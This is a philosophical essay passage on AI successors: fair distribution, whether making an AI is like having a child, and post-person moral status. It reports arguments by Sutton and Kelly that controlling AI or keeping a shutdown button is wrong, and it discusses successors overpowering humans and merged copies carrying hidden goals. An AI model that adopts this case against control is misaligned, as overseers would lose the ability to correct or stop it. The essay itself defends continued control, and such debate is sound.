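Inequality in a mixed society is also hard to measure. Arrhenius considers two measures, the sum and the average of the differences in welfare between every pair of individuals. If 100 humans at 12 live with 100 successors at 100, the average difference is about 44. With 1,000 successors, it falls to about 15, because most pairs now consist of two equally well-off successors, while the sum rises from 880,000 to 8.8 million. Arrhenius thinks that equal relationships should count for something, but that the average gives them too much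 weight. It would be odd to call the society fairer because the humans had become a smaller minority in it.

### An aristocracy somebody designed

In what Rawls calls a natural aristocracy, the law lets anyone compete for any career, and people with greater natural gifts may enjoy a better position only if giving them less would also leave those below them with less. He compares this to noblesse oblige, the idea that privilege carries duties, and adds in a footnote that even an ideal feudal system might try to satisfy the difference principle.

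Given that footnote, the difference principle by itself would not necessarily keep humans in charge. Successors who ruled over humans and gave them 40 each could claim to be this kind of aristocracy. If every alternative left humans with less, humans would have no objection under the principle alone.

Rawls rejected natural aristocracy because it does too little about the effects of social class. He thought the family and talents someone is born with are equally arbitrary morally, so anyone who worries about the influence of one should worry about the other. He therefore combined the difference principle with fair equality of opportunity. That would not stop more capable successors from winning every important post, so humans would have to rely mainly on their equal liberties.

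Rawls did not think the less talented should generally try to hold back the more talented. He argued that under the difference principle the less talented share in what greater abilities produce, and he described the distribution of talents as in some respects a common asset. By that reasoning, humans should not object to successors simply for being more capable.

The comparison is limited because nobody decides how a society's inborn talents are distributed. A successor's creators choose the size of the capability gap and can foresee some of its effects, so they have to justify the gap itself as well as the division of what it produces.

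The idea of a common asset could also be used against the successors. If their abilities belong to everyone, humans might, roughly as in P, put them to work and keep nearly all the proceeds. Rawls's view would not allow this if the successors were citizens, because they would then be the least advantaged group.

### Would everyone do better under utilitarianism?

If successors were vastly more productive than humans, a rule that favored the worst off might discourage production so much that it left even the humans worse off. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, makes this kind of argument about human societies.

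His model has two groups, entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. Entrepreneurs earn β times as much per hour as workers. A person's well-being is her hours of leisure plus the square root of her income. The state taxes the entrepreneurs at a rate *t* and gives the money to the workers, and everyone then chooses how long to work. The entrepreneurs work β(1 − *t*)/4 hours, so higher taxes make them work less.

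Chung calculates that a utilitarian state would set the tax at (β − 1)/2β and a Rawlsian state would set it twice as high. When β is below 3, the workers do better under the Rawlsian tax. When β is above 3, both groups do better under the utilitarian tax, so Chung concludes that the Rawlsian tax "levels everybody down". People behind the veil of ignorance could then choose utilitarianism without estimating any probabilities. He notes that in the United States, the average income of the richest fifth of the population was about 9.4 times that of the poorest fifth between 2010 and 2017. The gap between successors and humans could be far larger.

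The argument fails because of a mistake about the workers' hours. Chung's formula gives them (5 − β²)/16 hours of work under the utilitarian tax and (2 − β)/4 under the Rawlsian one. Both numbers are negative whenever β is 3 or more, and the model counts the negative hours as extra leisure. Shibata and Wiens (2025) point out in *Utilitarianism does not dominate* that this violates Chung's assumption that nobody can work less than zero hours, and show that his main result disappears once the assumption is enforced. They also object that he has the Rawlsian state choose an inefficient tax when a better one is available.

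The calculation can be repeated for β = 10 without negative hours. The well-being figures below exclude the fixed stock of free time everyone starts with.

| Calculation | Tax rate | Workers' hours | Workers' well-being | Entrepreneurs' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung's, utilitarian | 45% | −5.94 | 6.44 | 1.38 |
| Chung's, Rawlsian | 90% | −2 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Corrected, utilitarian | 28% | 0 | 2.24 | 1.81 |
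| Corrected, Rawlsian | 50% | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

In the corrected version, the workers live entirely on transfers. They do better under the Rawlsian tax and the entrepreneurs do better under the utilitarian one, so neither tax is better for everyone.

A sensible follower of Rawls would still avoid a tax so high that it hurt the workers. Chung denies that a Rawlsian state could borrow the utilitarian tax rate in such a case, because Rawls required a society to be open about the principle it follows. But a government could openly say it chose a lower tax because that was best for the least advantaged.

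Even without the mistake, the model would be a poor guide to successors, because it assumes that productive people dislike work and do less of it when taxes rise. A successor content to work without pay would need no incentive, however much more productive it was than humans, so the humans could receive much more without it producing any less.

The model also assumes that both groups get the same well-being from the same income, which is why a utilitarian would transfer money to the workers. If successors were super-beneficiaries, a utilitarian would want to transfer resources from humans to them, just as the total view ranks D above F in the invented example.

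### Giving the worst off priority, or enough

Prioritarianism is less strict than maximin, because large enough benefits to the better off can still outweigh benefits to the worse off. If we add up the square roots of everyone's welfare, D scores about 14,400, S about 10,300 and F about 8,400, with P and N far behind. D still beats F if we use logarithms, which give the worse off much more weight. There are ten successors for every human, and each gains so much in D that the extra weight for the humans makes little difference. Only an extremely steep weighting would protect the humans, and it would make the view close to maximin.

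On a sufficiency view, what matters is that everyone has enough. This fits the creation of successors rather well, because creators could refuse to build beings who would have too little without being obliged to build every being who would have plenty. Once the humans had enough, it would not matter how rich the successors were.

The usual objections to this view concern its reliance on a cut-off. It may give implausible answers in lifeboat cases, where there is enough to save some people but not all. It also seems to give enormous importance to a tiny gain that carries someone across the cut-off. *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’* (2022) defends sufficiency views against both objections, which Chung had pressed in other work.

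For successors, the main difficulty is deciding how much is enough. If 10 is enough, N, S and F are acceptable, but D leaves the humans with too little and P leaves the successors with too little. If people need 15, only F is acceptable. If 5 is enough, the creators may choose D, and the humans can't object to losing 4 of their 10 units because they would still have enough.

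## Is making a successor like having a child?

Some defenders of succession regard making a more capable AI as the same kind of act as having a child. Nobody asks a couple who want a baby to show that it will benefit the worst off. The child may grow up to be cleverer than all the neighbours and take a job that an older worker wanted, but hardly anyone thinks the parents need the neighbours' permission. If the comparison is right, people who object to making a more capable AI want a protection that no generation has ever had.

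### The case for letting go

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns who need constant parental care. He expected them to mature into beings as complex as humans within a century, and eventually to go far beyond us. In 1995 he told *Wired* that people could build "Robot children" suited to new conditions (passage reproduced by Elon University).

In *AIs will be our mind children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson compares AIs to people who might settle in space. Once some people live in space and others on Earth, those on Earth might have reason to side with Earth. Before then, he argues, both groups are only possible descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to either. He thinks the same is true of AIs, which would spread through the space of possible minds instead of physical space.

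Richard Sutton compares AIs to children to argue against controlling them. Slashdot quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to see them as alien and be horrified. He warned people against feeling that being here first entitles them to a good position forever. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further on his blog, The Technium, writing that it would be cruel to keep children under control for good and that the same will be true of robots.

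The argument is that people may have children more capable than themselves, and wrong nobody by doing so, even though those children will eventually take over the older generation's jobs, property and authority. Making a successor system is similar in every way that matters, so it wrongs nobody either. Sutton and Kelly also seem to want the stronger conclusion that keeping control would be wrong. A father who ends his daughter's schooling so that she can never earn more than he does treats her badly, and a laboratory that holds its AI back might be treating it badly too.

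Patel answered that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to it. He thinks parents should teach their children to be honest and to refuse to take part in harmful projects, without planning their careers, and that AI developers could aim for something similar. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, but he conceded that change ought to be voluntary, even though he thinks succession is inevitable.

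Moravec's forecast was much less like a family than his metaphor suggests. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected humans to deny robots the vote, live on taxes from robot companies and write laws directly into the companies' software. He had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. It would be unacceptable to treat a child this way. He also predicted that the companies would understand human psychology well enough to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", which might put humans in the role of the child.

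### Who pays for a new person?

Having a child does place burdens on other people. A new person needs a home, a school and a doctor, and on most egalitarian views has as strong a claim to the world's resources as anyone already here. If those resources don't grow, everyone else's fair share shrinks.

Philosophers disagree about who should bear this cost. Eric Rakowski argued in *Equal Justice* (1991) that the parents should, because they chose to have the child and he saw no reason why their choice should reduce what other people may claim.

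*Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), by Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, treats the benefits and costs of having children differently. If a couple's children benefit everyone, justice need not require others to subsidise the couple, because people don't generally have to pay for benefits they never asked for. But if the children would leave others with less, justice may require a tax on the parents.

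Serena Olsaretti argues in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013) that society should share the costs of raising children. Many states pay pensions out of taxes on the next generation's wages, so childless people receive money from workers whom others raised, under rules that the whole society maintains. She thinks it is unfair to share the benefits of children in this way and leave all the costs to their parents.

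John Rawls wrote very little about population size, but he remarked that families must raise enough citizens to maintain an enduring society. Tim Meijers takes the title of *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers* (2017) from that remark, and argues that a Rawlsian can call a population too small or too large as a matter of justice. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls also held that a people that fails to regulate its numbers may not make up for it by conquest, or by moving into another people's territory without consent. If successors formed a people of their own, this rule would be useful to humans, because however much successors multiplied, they could not move onto our land without our consent.

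Suppose ten people share a fixed resource of 100, so that each has 10. In one case two of them have a child. In the other, the same two start a company and make 90 copies of an AI system that has moral status.

| Case | Each maker | Each of the other eight | Each newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 10 | 10 | – |
| One child, equal shares | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| One child, makers pay | 6.7 | 10 | 6.7 |
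| 90 copies, equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 copies, makers pay | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |

If everyone gets an equal share, adding the child takes less than a tenth of what each of the others had, which most people would put up with, but adding the copies takes nine tenths. If the makers must instead provide for the newcomers from their own shares, the other eight lose nothing, but the two makers have only 20 between them to divide with 90 copies.

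The copies are then nearly destitute through no fault of their own. The same thing happens to children whose parents can't afford them, and states usually help because it would be unfair to make the child suffer for its parents' decision. But if the copies need rescuing, the other eight end up paying for them after all. Requiring makers to pay therefore protects third parties only if somebody enforces the requirement before the copies are made. The company would have to show in advance that it had the 900 units needed to give every copy the original share of 10.

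It might have them if the copies were productive. If each copy added at least 10 units to the shared supply, all 100 individuals could have 10 or more, and the original ten would lose nothing. Human population growth has often worked roughly like this, since people produce things as well as consume them, and successors might be far more productive. The argument that successors would leave existing people with less is therefore strongest for goods that nobody can produce more of, such as land.

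Olsaretti's argument could also count against humans who lived on the successors' taxes. Moravec proposed lowering the retirement age "towards birth", until robot companies supported nearly everybody through a public pension. If the robots had moral status, the pensioners could hardly say that only the company was responsible for meeting the robots' needs. But the company would have a much weaker case for a subsidy than parents do, because it could sell the robots' labor and keep the money, which parents can't do with their children's labor.

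### Most people would be neighbours

Sutton's phrase "our offspring" treats all of humanity as the parents, but for almost everyone alive, a successor would be more like a neighbour's child. Most people would play no direct part in creating it. They may have written some of the text it learned from, but that wouldn't make them its parents, just as a novelist isn't the parent of every child who grows up reading her books.

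We usually accept the burdens our neighbours' children place on us because having children is central to many people's lives, and because we have the same freedom ourselves. Neither reason applies well to a company. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a company has no welfare of its own, so creating an AI is not an important good for it. They add that a company cannot easily appeal to liberty if it admits that its AI could endanger humanity. Bradley and Saad make these points on behalf of the AI, but the humans affected by its creation can make them too.

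The company's engineers and investors do have welfare, and an engineer might care about a system almost as a parent would. But under a ban, most of them would lose only money or one interesting job among several. It is hard to see why that loss should give them the latitude we give parents.

Another important difference is that millions of couples have children separately, so nobody decides what the next generation will be like. A few companies, however, could give almost all AI successors the same aims and the same mistakes. Sutton told Patel that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons anyway. He is probably right, but that is a poor reason to leave them with even less influence.

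This difference seems to rule out using the analogy to let the companies impose costs on others. Parents may impose such costs because of what parenthood means to people, and the companies don't have that reason.

### Waiting one's turn

A human child spends years too weak and ignorant to displace anyone. By the time she runs the family business, her parents are usually ready to retire. A capable AI system might also begin as a clumsy prototype, but once engineers have trained it, they can install it in thousands of offices in a week. A manager of 35 might then live another fifty years in a world where nobody needs his judgment.

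Human succession is also fair because it is slow. A woman who at 65 hands her post to a younger colleague probably took it over at 40 from someone older. Over a whole life, people get a turn at being in charge. If AI successors took over within a few years, young people would never get the turn that older people have already had. Moravec described his plan as the retirement of the entire human race, which would include people too young to have started work.

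This objection is about speed, so it would be much weaker against successors who took over gradually across several generations, and it can't rule out succession altogether. But it does undermine any appeal to the natural order of the generations by people who expect succession to be complete within a decade.

### Aims that somebody chose

Parents influence their children's values but can't choose them. A child is also human, and so will almost certainly feel affection, get tired and need other people. The maker of an AI system would have far more control over what it wanted, and nothing guarantees that its desires would fall within the human range.

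Sutton points out this difference himself. He told Patel that the universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design. Humans can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects people to understand the AIs they design and so be able to change them. If he is right, the makers are responsible for their creations' aims in a way that no parent is. If the makers don't understand what they have built, they are releasing something powerful whose motives nobody knows, which also isn't much like having a child.

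The question about the button is weaker than it looks, for a similar reason. Parents don't need a button, partly because no single child can overpower everybody else. If a grown son becomes violent, his parents can call the police. A successor system might be stronger than the police, in which case humans might not control any choice after the initial one.

Comparing a successor to a child raises a problem, because if the system is a person, switching it off for good may be killing it. Someone who accepts that could conclude, as Sutton does, that people should stop assuming they must control AI. They could also conclude that nobody should create a person who might have to be killed.

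### How many claimants is a copied mind?

Parents have children one or two at a time, and a country takes decades to double its population through births. But *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller stresses that the true figure could differ by several orders of magnitude. He also counts systems by easily observed traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and leaves open whether they would have experiences or rights. The largest group in his middle scenario is virtual friends, assistants and game characters, most of which would presumably not be successor systems.

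Rapid growth alone doesn't make the analogy fail, because a state could license copying. Deciding what to count is the greater difficulty. Shiller notes that one model running on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts a hundred because he is interested in the roles people see the systems playing, but someone counting models would count one.

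Suppose a system with a fair share of 10 units makes nine copies of itself in the morning and merges with them in the evening. If each copy has a full claim, the group can demand 100 units before the merger, and any system can gain more for its own kind by copying itself. If all ten count as one individual, deleting nine of them before the merger seems to kill nobody, even if each has formed its own friendships and plans that day.

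A sensible compromise would be to let copies divide the original's property and votes but give each one full protection against cruelty and destruction. This follows the rule that makers should bear the burden of what they make, with the system itself as the maker. Children don't have to share their mother's single vote, but a system could make nine voting copies of itself in a morning, and no mother can produce adult voters that quickly.

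Sutton suggested to Patel that a system might send out copies to learn things and then merge what they had learned back into itself. He worried that a returning copy might carry hidden goals or change the original so much that it would effectively be destroyed. A promise the original had made to humans might not survive the merger, and it would be hard to say who should be held to it.

If engineers can restore a system from a backup exactly as it was last night, it may lose only one day to a data center fire, whereas a human who dies in a house fire loses everything. In an emergency, that would be a good reason to rescue the human, and it doesn't depend on favoring our own species. It holds only if the restored system is the same individual and not a replacement with the same memories. Bradley and Saad doubt that there is an easy way to settle such questions, and they ask when a company should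 make backups and what would stop it from deleting them later.

### Creating someone in order to use them

Bradley and Saad are mainly concerned with wrongs to the AI itself, rather than the human complaints discussed so far. Their example is Emma, a simulated human brain that a fictional company, OpenMind, builds in the 2080s from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she isn't dangerous, the company erases her memories, tricks her into believing she has escaped, and makes her feel fear whenever she thinks something undesirable. One stage lasts about ten million years for her but less than two years in the outside world.

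They give six reasons for thinking that creating Emma wrongs her when having a child normally wouldn't.

- OpenMind wants her for what she can do, and has no plan to love her or to make her happy for her own sake.
- It can foresee that it will harm her, and that the harm will mostly not be for her benefit.
- Because she spends so long in training, these harms are far greater than those in an ordinary human life.
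- The company may have to create and destroy many failed versions to get one that works.
- Creating her is not part of a worthwhile life for OpenMind, since a company doesn't have one.
- OpenMind can't appeal to reproductive freedom, given that it knows she may be dangerous and will restrict her own freedom to reproduce.

These reasons are strongest together. Some depend on how the company treats Emma and would disappear if it treated her better. A human couple may also have a child for bad reasons, perhaps to inherit a title, and still turn out to be good parents. Bradley and Saad don't say that every AI would suffer as Emma does, or that nobody could create such a system ethically.

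The company's most natural defense is that Emma's life is worth living overall, and that she would never have existed without the testing. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If he had helped a colleague get a large pay rise, he still couldn't justify punching her in the nose by saying she was better off overall. They add that one copy of Emma being happy doesn't benefit another copy that the company deleted.

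OpenMind would have a weak case for saying that it destroys dangerous versions in self-defense. The company made them knowing the risk, and many were too confused to threaten anyone when it deleted them.

Designing a system that wants to serve might not avoid these problems. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the sun to collect data because its makers gave it that desire. They think creating Sun Probe for a sufficiently trivial mission would be wrong, because the probe would value its own life too little. Bradley and Saad agree and add that nobody could build Emma with finished values from the start. The company would have to shape her values using the methods that need justifying, so any consent she gave at the end would come too late to justify them.

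All of this assumes that the system has morally important interests, which is much easier to believe of a simulated human brain than of a program with an unfamiliar design. Bradley and Saad think the problem extends to advanced versions of today's AI systems if those systems merit moral consideration, and that a non-negligible chance of having interests is enough to merit it.

The argument poses a problem for Sutton's use of the analogy. If successors are enough like children that controlling them is wrong, their makers must either wrong them by using the usual methods of protecting everyone else or put existing people at risk. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay creating such systems until the ethical problems are solved, rather than release them uncontrolled.

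### Conklin's argument for holding back

A utilitarian might think that we have a duty to create super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) accepts that such a duty could exist on some theories but argues that stronger reasons override it. She thinks the duty probably wouldn't arise on a broadly Kantian view, because we have obligations only to beings who exist or will exist.

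Conklin's argument borrows from anti-natalism, the view that people should have fewer children or none. Some anti-natalists think that humans are too wicked to continue or that life is too painful. Conklin uses a milder version, in which people should have fewer children for a while so that humanity can survive climate change and flourish later. She argues that AI super-beneficiaries would create a similar threat to themselves. Their hardware needs rare metals, wears out quickly and uses a lot of energy. Producing ever more of them would exhaust the metals and worsen climate change, and floods and fires would destroy data centers as well as houses.

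The comparison is useful because it treats AIs and humans alike. If having too many children can be wrong for the sake of humanity, then creating too many AIs can be wrong for the sake of AIs. But the argument depends heavily on current technology. Better recycling or solar power would weaken it, and super-beneficiaries might be very good at developing both.

Conklin's argument also doesn't show that a utilitarian should create no super-beneficiaries. A farmer who knows that a thousand cows would ruin his pasture has a reason to stop at a hundred, not to give up farming. A utilitarian would aim for the largest population of super-beneficiaries that could last. If energy were the limit, the utilitarian might suggest having fewer humans instead, since each of them would use resources that could produce more happiness elsewhere. The argument therefore protects existing people less than denying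 that the duty exists would.

### Making happy people

People usually deny it by appealing to what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, which Johann Frick discusses. This is the belief that a child's expected misery is a reason not to have her, but her expected happiness is no reason to have her. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

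The asymmetry is easy to explain if those who never exist have no complaint. But once a happy child exists, her parents would wrong her by leaving her hungry, even though they had no obligation to have her.

In the invented example, the asymmetry removes the successors' happiness, which was the main argument for option D, but option S is still worth choosing for the humans' sake. But the asymmetry is hard to state without absurd results. Any child has some chance of a terrible life. If that chance counts against having her and the much larger chance of a good life counts for nothing, nobody should have children. Most defenders of the asymmetry don't believe this, so they need to say that the prospect of a good life can justify the risk to a child without requiring anyone to have children.

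Pointing to a good chance of a good life works reasonably well as a justification for a couple with one child, because the child who runs the risk is also the one who would enjoy the good life. It works less well for a laboratory that makes 1,000 systems and knows from experience that about ten will be miserable, even though the laboratory can say that each system had a 99% chance of a good life when it was made. A country's parents, taken together, can also predict that some of their children will suffer, and few people condemn them for it. But the laboratory controls the whole process and could wait until it had found out what goes wrong. This makes its gamble harder to excuse, especially if waiting would have been easy.

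If a copy of an AI system is a new individual, the asymmetry implies that nobody has a duty to make it, however happy it would be. But if a copy is more life for the existing system, making one benefits that system, and the asymmetry gives no reason to ignore that benefit. So humans who rely on the asymmetry to limit the number of successors must also claim that each copy is a new individual.

### What survives of the analogy

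The comparison with children supports the view that nobody has a right to remain the most capable, since parents don't wrong their neighbours by having a brilliant daughter. It also shows that a successor with moral status would have claims even if most people had never wanted it to exist, just as an unplanned child has the same rights as any other.

Comparing a successor to a child doesn't justify a company in disregarding everyone else, because parenthood carries demanding obligations. Parents must be able to provide for their children and shouldn't have more than they can support, leaving others to feed them. They should not have a child whose life they expect to be wretched, or raise one to be a servant. While the child is young, they have to supervise her, and they may have to pay for damage she causes. They should bring her up to treat other people decently, and then let her go when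 she is ready to live among them.

A company that took on these duties would have to set aside resources for its successors before making them, limit how many it made, and answer for the damage they did. It would also have to keep control of them for as long as they might be dangerous, without treating them as Bradley and Saad's company treats Emma. If it could not do both, a good parent's choice would be to wait. Even successors raised well would not be entitled to take what belongs to other people. Grown children may earn more than their neighbours and win elections against them, but they have to buy their own houses rather than take their neighbours'.

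## Is making a successor like creating posthumans?

Even the most gifted child grows up to have the same rights as everyone else, but a successor system might be so far beyond us that it mattered more than we do, as most people think a human matters more than a sheep. Philosophers have discussed this possibility mainly in connection with posthumans, people whom drugs, genetic changes or implants have taken far outside the normal human range. Some posthumans might be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. Everyone else would then be a "mere person".

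In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar describes raising someone's moral status as giving her a stronger claim to good treatment and more protection against harm, whether or not she behaves any better.

### Is there anything above a person?

Much of the debate responds to a 2009 paper by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argued that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On the Kantian view he favored, a person is someone who can reason about what to do, answer for her actions and hold others to account. A judge may do this better than a teenager, but both meet the threshold for being a person, and the judge has no more right to life than the teenager. Someone given even greater powers of reasoning would be what Buchanan called "an enhanced person", with the same status as before. He granted that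 a higher status might exist even if we can't imagine it, but he found the idea unconvincing without an account of what it would take to have that status.

Agar replies that there can be more than one threshold. A language school sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences among intermediate students don't change their class, but a large enough improvement moves a student up. Similarly, all humans might belong to one class, and a being with vastly greater powers to the next.

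Agar also thinks we shouldn't expect to be able to describe the higher class. If membership requires a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, at least clumsily, and would already be a member. He therefore thinks we should defer to cleverer beings about moral status, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1. He predicts that they would recognize a status above that of persons, because we already recognize three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and there is no upper limit to how well a being can reason.

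Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, object that rocks have no moral status, which leaves Agar with only two levels, sheep and persons. Those two aren't on the same scale either, because sheep count for their ability to feel and persons for their ability to reason about what to do. Extending the series upward makes little sense if its members don't differ in the same respect. Mihailov and Dragomir add that moral progress has usually meant including more beings, as with women's rights and the protection of animals, so cleverer beings might be less inclined than we are to rank others.

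Deferring to cleverer beings is also riskier on questions of moral status than in mathematics, because post-persons would gain a great deal if their status were higher than ours, whereas mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1. Agar asks us to defer only to sincere judges, but a sincere judge can still be biased, and it might be hard to establish that an AI system is even sincere. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a robot that patrols a shopping mall and chats with customers. If they asked whether it was conscious, its answer, whether yes or no, could simply reflect its training.

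Perhaps talk of moral status is only shorthand for differences in what others can do to a being. We can't hurt a rock. We can hurt a sheep, and we can hurt a person and also betray her or wreck her plans. If so, greater capacities would bring a higher status only if they made some new kind of wrong possible, and it isn't obvious that being much better at reasoning would do so. Some capacities seem irrelevant to status. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles per hour, which would be radical but would give nobody a reason to think she mattered more.

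### Losing one's protection

Agar worries that mere persons would have weaker moral claims than they have now if post-persons existed. He supposes that post-persons would respect every claim mere persons had, so his worry doesn't depend on post-persons being cruel.

Persons already lack absolute protection against being sacrificed to save others. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses what makes humans inviolable, and Agar takes from McMahan the idea that inviolability comes in degrees. It might be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a whole town, but saving the same number of people might not justify sacrificing a post-person.

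Such emergencies are rare, so Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, where sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We don't allow lethal experiments on people for medical progress, but we do allow them on rhesus monkeys. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on mere persons in the same way. Human bodies would be ideal for studying the diseases of post-persons who had developed from humans.

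Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls this a "meta-harm", the harm of becoming more liable to be harmed permissibly. A medieval outlaw was in a similar position, because anyone could kill him without committing a crime. He had lost something valuable even if nobody ever attacked him. Unlike Agar's mere persons, though, he could still object that killing him was morally wrong. If post-persons used mere persons in an experiment, they would be acting rightly. The mere persons could complain only about whoever had created the post-persons, knowing what was likely to follow.

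This would be a serious complaint against the makers of successor systems, since it could apply even if the successors never misbehaved. Whether it succeeds depends on why persons are immune from being sacrificed for other people's benefit. One explanation is that they can reason about what to do, which would remain true whoever else came to exist. The other is that nobody outranks them, in which case they would lose their immunity as soon as somebody did.

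Agar prefers the second explanation. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to cure humans, and he infers that beings of lower status may generally be sacrificed for those of higher status. But carrots and monkeys can't reason about what to do the way persons can, so the first explanation fits these examples just as well. Agar's explanation also implies that a woman could lose much of her protection against being killed because a distant laboratory had created post-persons, even though nothing about her had changed. The first explanation seems more plausible, and if it is correct, post-persons could exist without mere persons losing their immunity.

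### Harms that are compensated or outweighed

Agar doubts that mere persons would get enough in return for their weaker protection. Researchers have used monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for an expensive treatment. He thinks mere persons would probably receive benefits only after post-persons had everything they needed.

Douglas replies that Agar has forgotten his own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone. Humans often mistreat animals, so the right comparison is with a world where humans treat animals only in morally justified ways. It isn't clear that animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans, because morality might require humans to compensate them generously.

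Option S in the invented example, which raises each human's welfare from 10 to 12, illustrates what compensation might mean. Suppose successors would then be permitted to kill some humans for great benefits, and a human they killed would have a welfare of 0. Each human's expected welfare would still be above 10 as long as the chance of being killed was below one in six. Few people would accept this bargain. It compensates people for the risk but does nothing for those who are killed.

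Even if mere persons ended up worse off, Douglas thinks the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm. He imagines a world that has all the animals we know but no people, and a godlike observer who can create people. Their arrival would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doesn't think it's clear that creating people would be wrong, and he suggests the same might be true of creating post-persons.

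The example is less neutral than it looks, because everyone who considers it belongs to the group that benefits. Unlike the animals, we can ask for the decision to be justified to us. Telling us that the successors will have wonderful lives doesn't answer our complaint if, as Michael Otsuka and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns hold, they would have had no complaint about never existing.

Giving up the idea of ranks may not avoid the whole problem. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) describes Buchanan's contrast between a respect-based view, on which everyone above the threshold deserves equal respect, and an interest-based view, which has no thresholds and compares the interests at stake. Nobody could outrank us on an interest-based view, but a being with stronger interests could still be owed more. If a doctor has one dose of a medicine that could save either a posthuman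 with a thousand years of rich experience ahead or a human with thirty ordinary years left, the doctor may have to give it to the posthuman. Super-beneficiaries would raise the same problem.

Equal status on the respect-based view wouldn't guarantee humans a say, either. According to Gray, Buchanan worried that posthumans might exclude ordinary people from their institutions, much as bridge players might limit the participation of people who can only play Go Fish. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, compares this to adults keeping children out of politics. But being capable of far more sophisticated cooperation wouldn't necessarily entitle posthumans to exclude us. Children are excluded only until they grow up, and adults with ordinary abilities can already govern themselves. If posthumans wanted more complicated institutions, they could create their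 own without abolishing ours.

### Could the enhanced matter less?

Gray argues that radically enhanced people would have a lower moral status than ours, rather than a higher one, as is usually feared. Implants and light-sensitive brain cells might one day let them control their moods directly and switch off pain or fear whenever they liked.

In one of Gray's cases, a patient needs an organ, and volunteers are ready to donate at two hospitals that differ only in whether they use anesthetics. We should take the organ from the hospital that uses them. Gray thinks this gives us a reason to prefer an enhanced donor, who could block the pain herself. Gray also thinks enhanced people should board the lifeboats last on a sinking ship, because they could drown without terror and would already have experienced more in the years they had lived. Gray concludes that a being's moral status depends on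 how vulnerable it is to harm.

These are reasonable grounds for deciding whom to help first, but they don't show that anyone matters less. Gray mentions mutations that greatly reduce people's sensitivity to pain. If only one painkiller were left, we should give it to someone without such a mutation, but killing someone with the mutation would be just as wrong as killing anyone else.

Judging AI by vulnerability would also lead to conflicting conclusions. An accident might do little harm to a system with backups and adjustable moods, but its owner could delete it or rewrite its aims, which nobody can do so easily to a human.

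### People could become posthuman

Douglas points out that existing people who are enhanced into post-persons may benefit, because they become less liable to be sacrificed. This assumes that they remain the same individuals afterwards. A government could offer the enhancement to everyone, as it offers vaccines, and parents who refused it for themselves might still be glad that their children could have it.

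Building an AI successor from scratch does not raise any existing human to a higher status. It is much closer to the godlike observer case, where one group comes into existence and another is made worse off. Agar's objection is therefore stronger against AI post-persons than against posthumans, provided that AI systems could be post-persons.

### Capability without status

A posthuman starts out as a conscious human, so we would need a special reason to think that enhancement had ended her experiences. But we can't presume that an AI system is conscious, however capable it is.

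Agar says his argument applies to any account on which personhood requires a cognitive capacity. Taken literally, this could make an unconscious machine a post-person if it reasoned well enough. But Schwitzgebel thinks an AI system without any conscious experiences would fall far short of being even a person. He believes most philosophers who emphasize rational thought would agree that such thought has to belong to a conscious, or at least potentially conscious, life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of artificial persons is an exception, but it concerns claims to fair political terms, and having such claims wouldn't show that a system mattered more than a human.

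If Schwitzgebel is right, an unconscious successor wouldn't have a higher moral status than humans, so it wouldn't weaken anyone's protection against harm. Agar's objection would then not apply. Neither would Douglas's main reply, because the successor would have no rich and fulfilling life to outweigh what humans lost. Humans could still lose their land or their government to the machine, and this would be harder to defend than losing them to post-persons, who would at least enjoy what they took.

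Conscious AI might be difficult to rank by moral status. Schwitzgebel notes that humans seem to exceed other animals in their capacities for both reason and pleasure and suffering, so we have never had to decide which matters more. An AI system might reason as well as a human but feel very little, or feel intense pleasure but be almost unable to make choices. Such a system would match or exceed us in one respect and fall below us in another, so calling it a post-person would assume an answer to the unsettled question of which capacity matters more.

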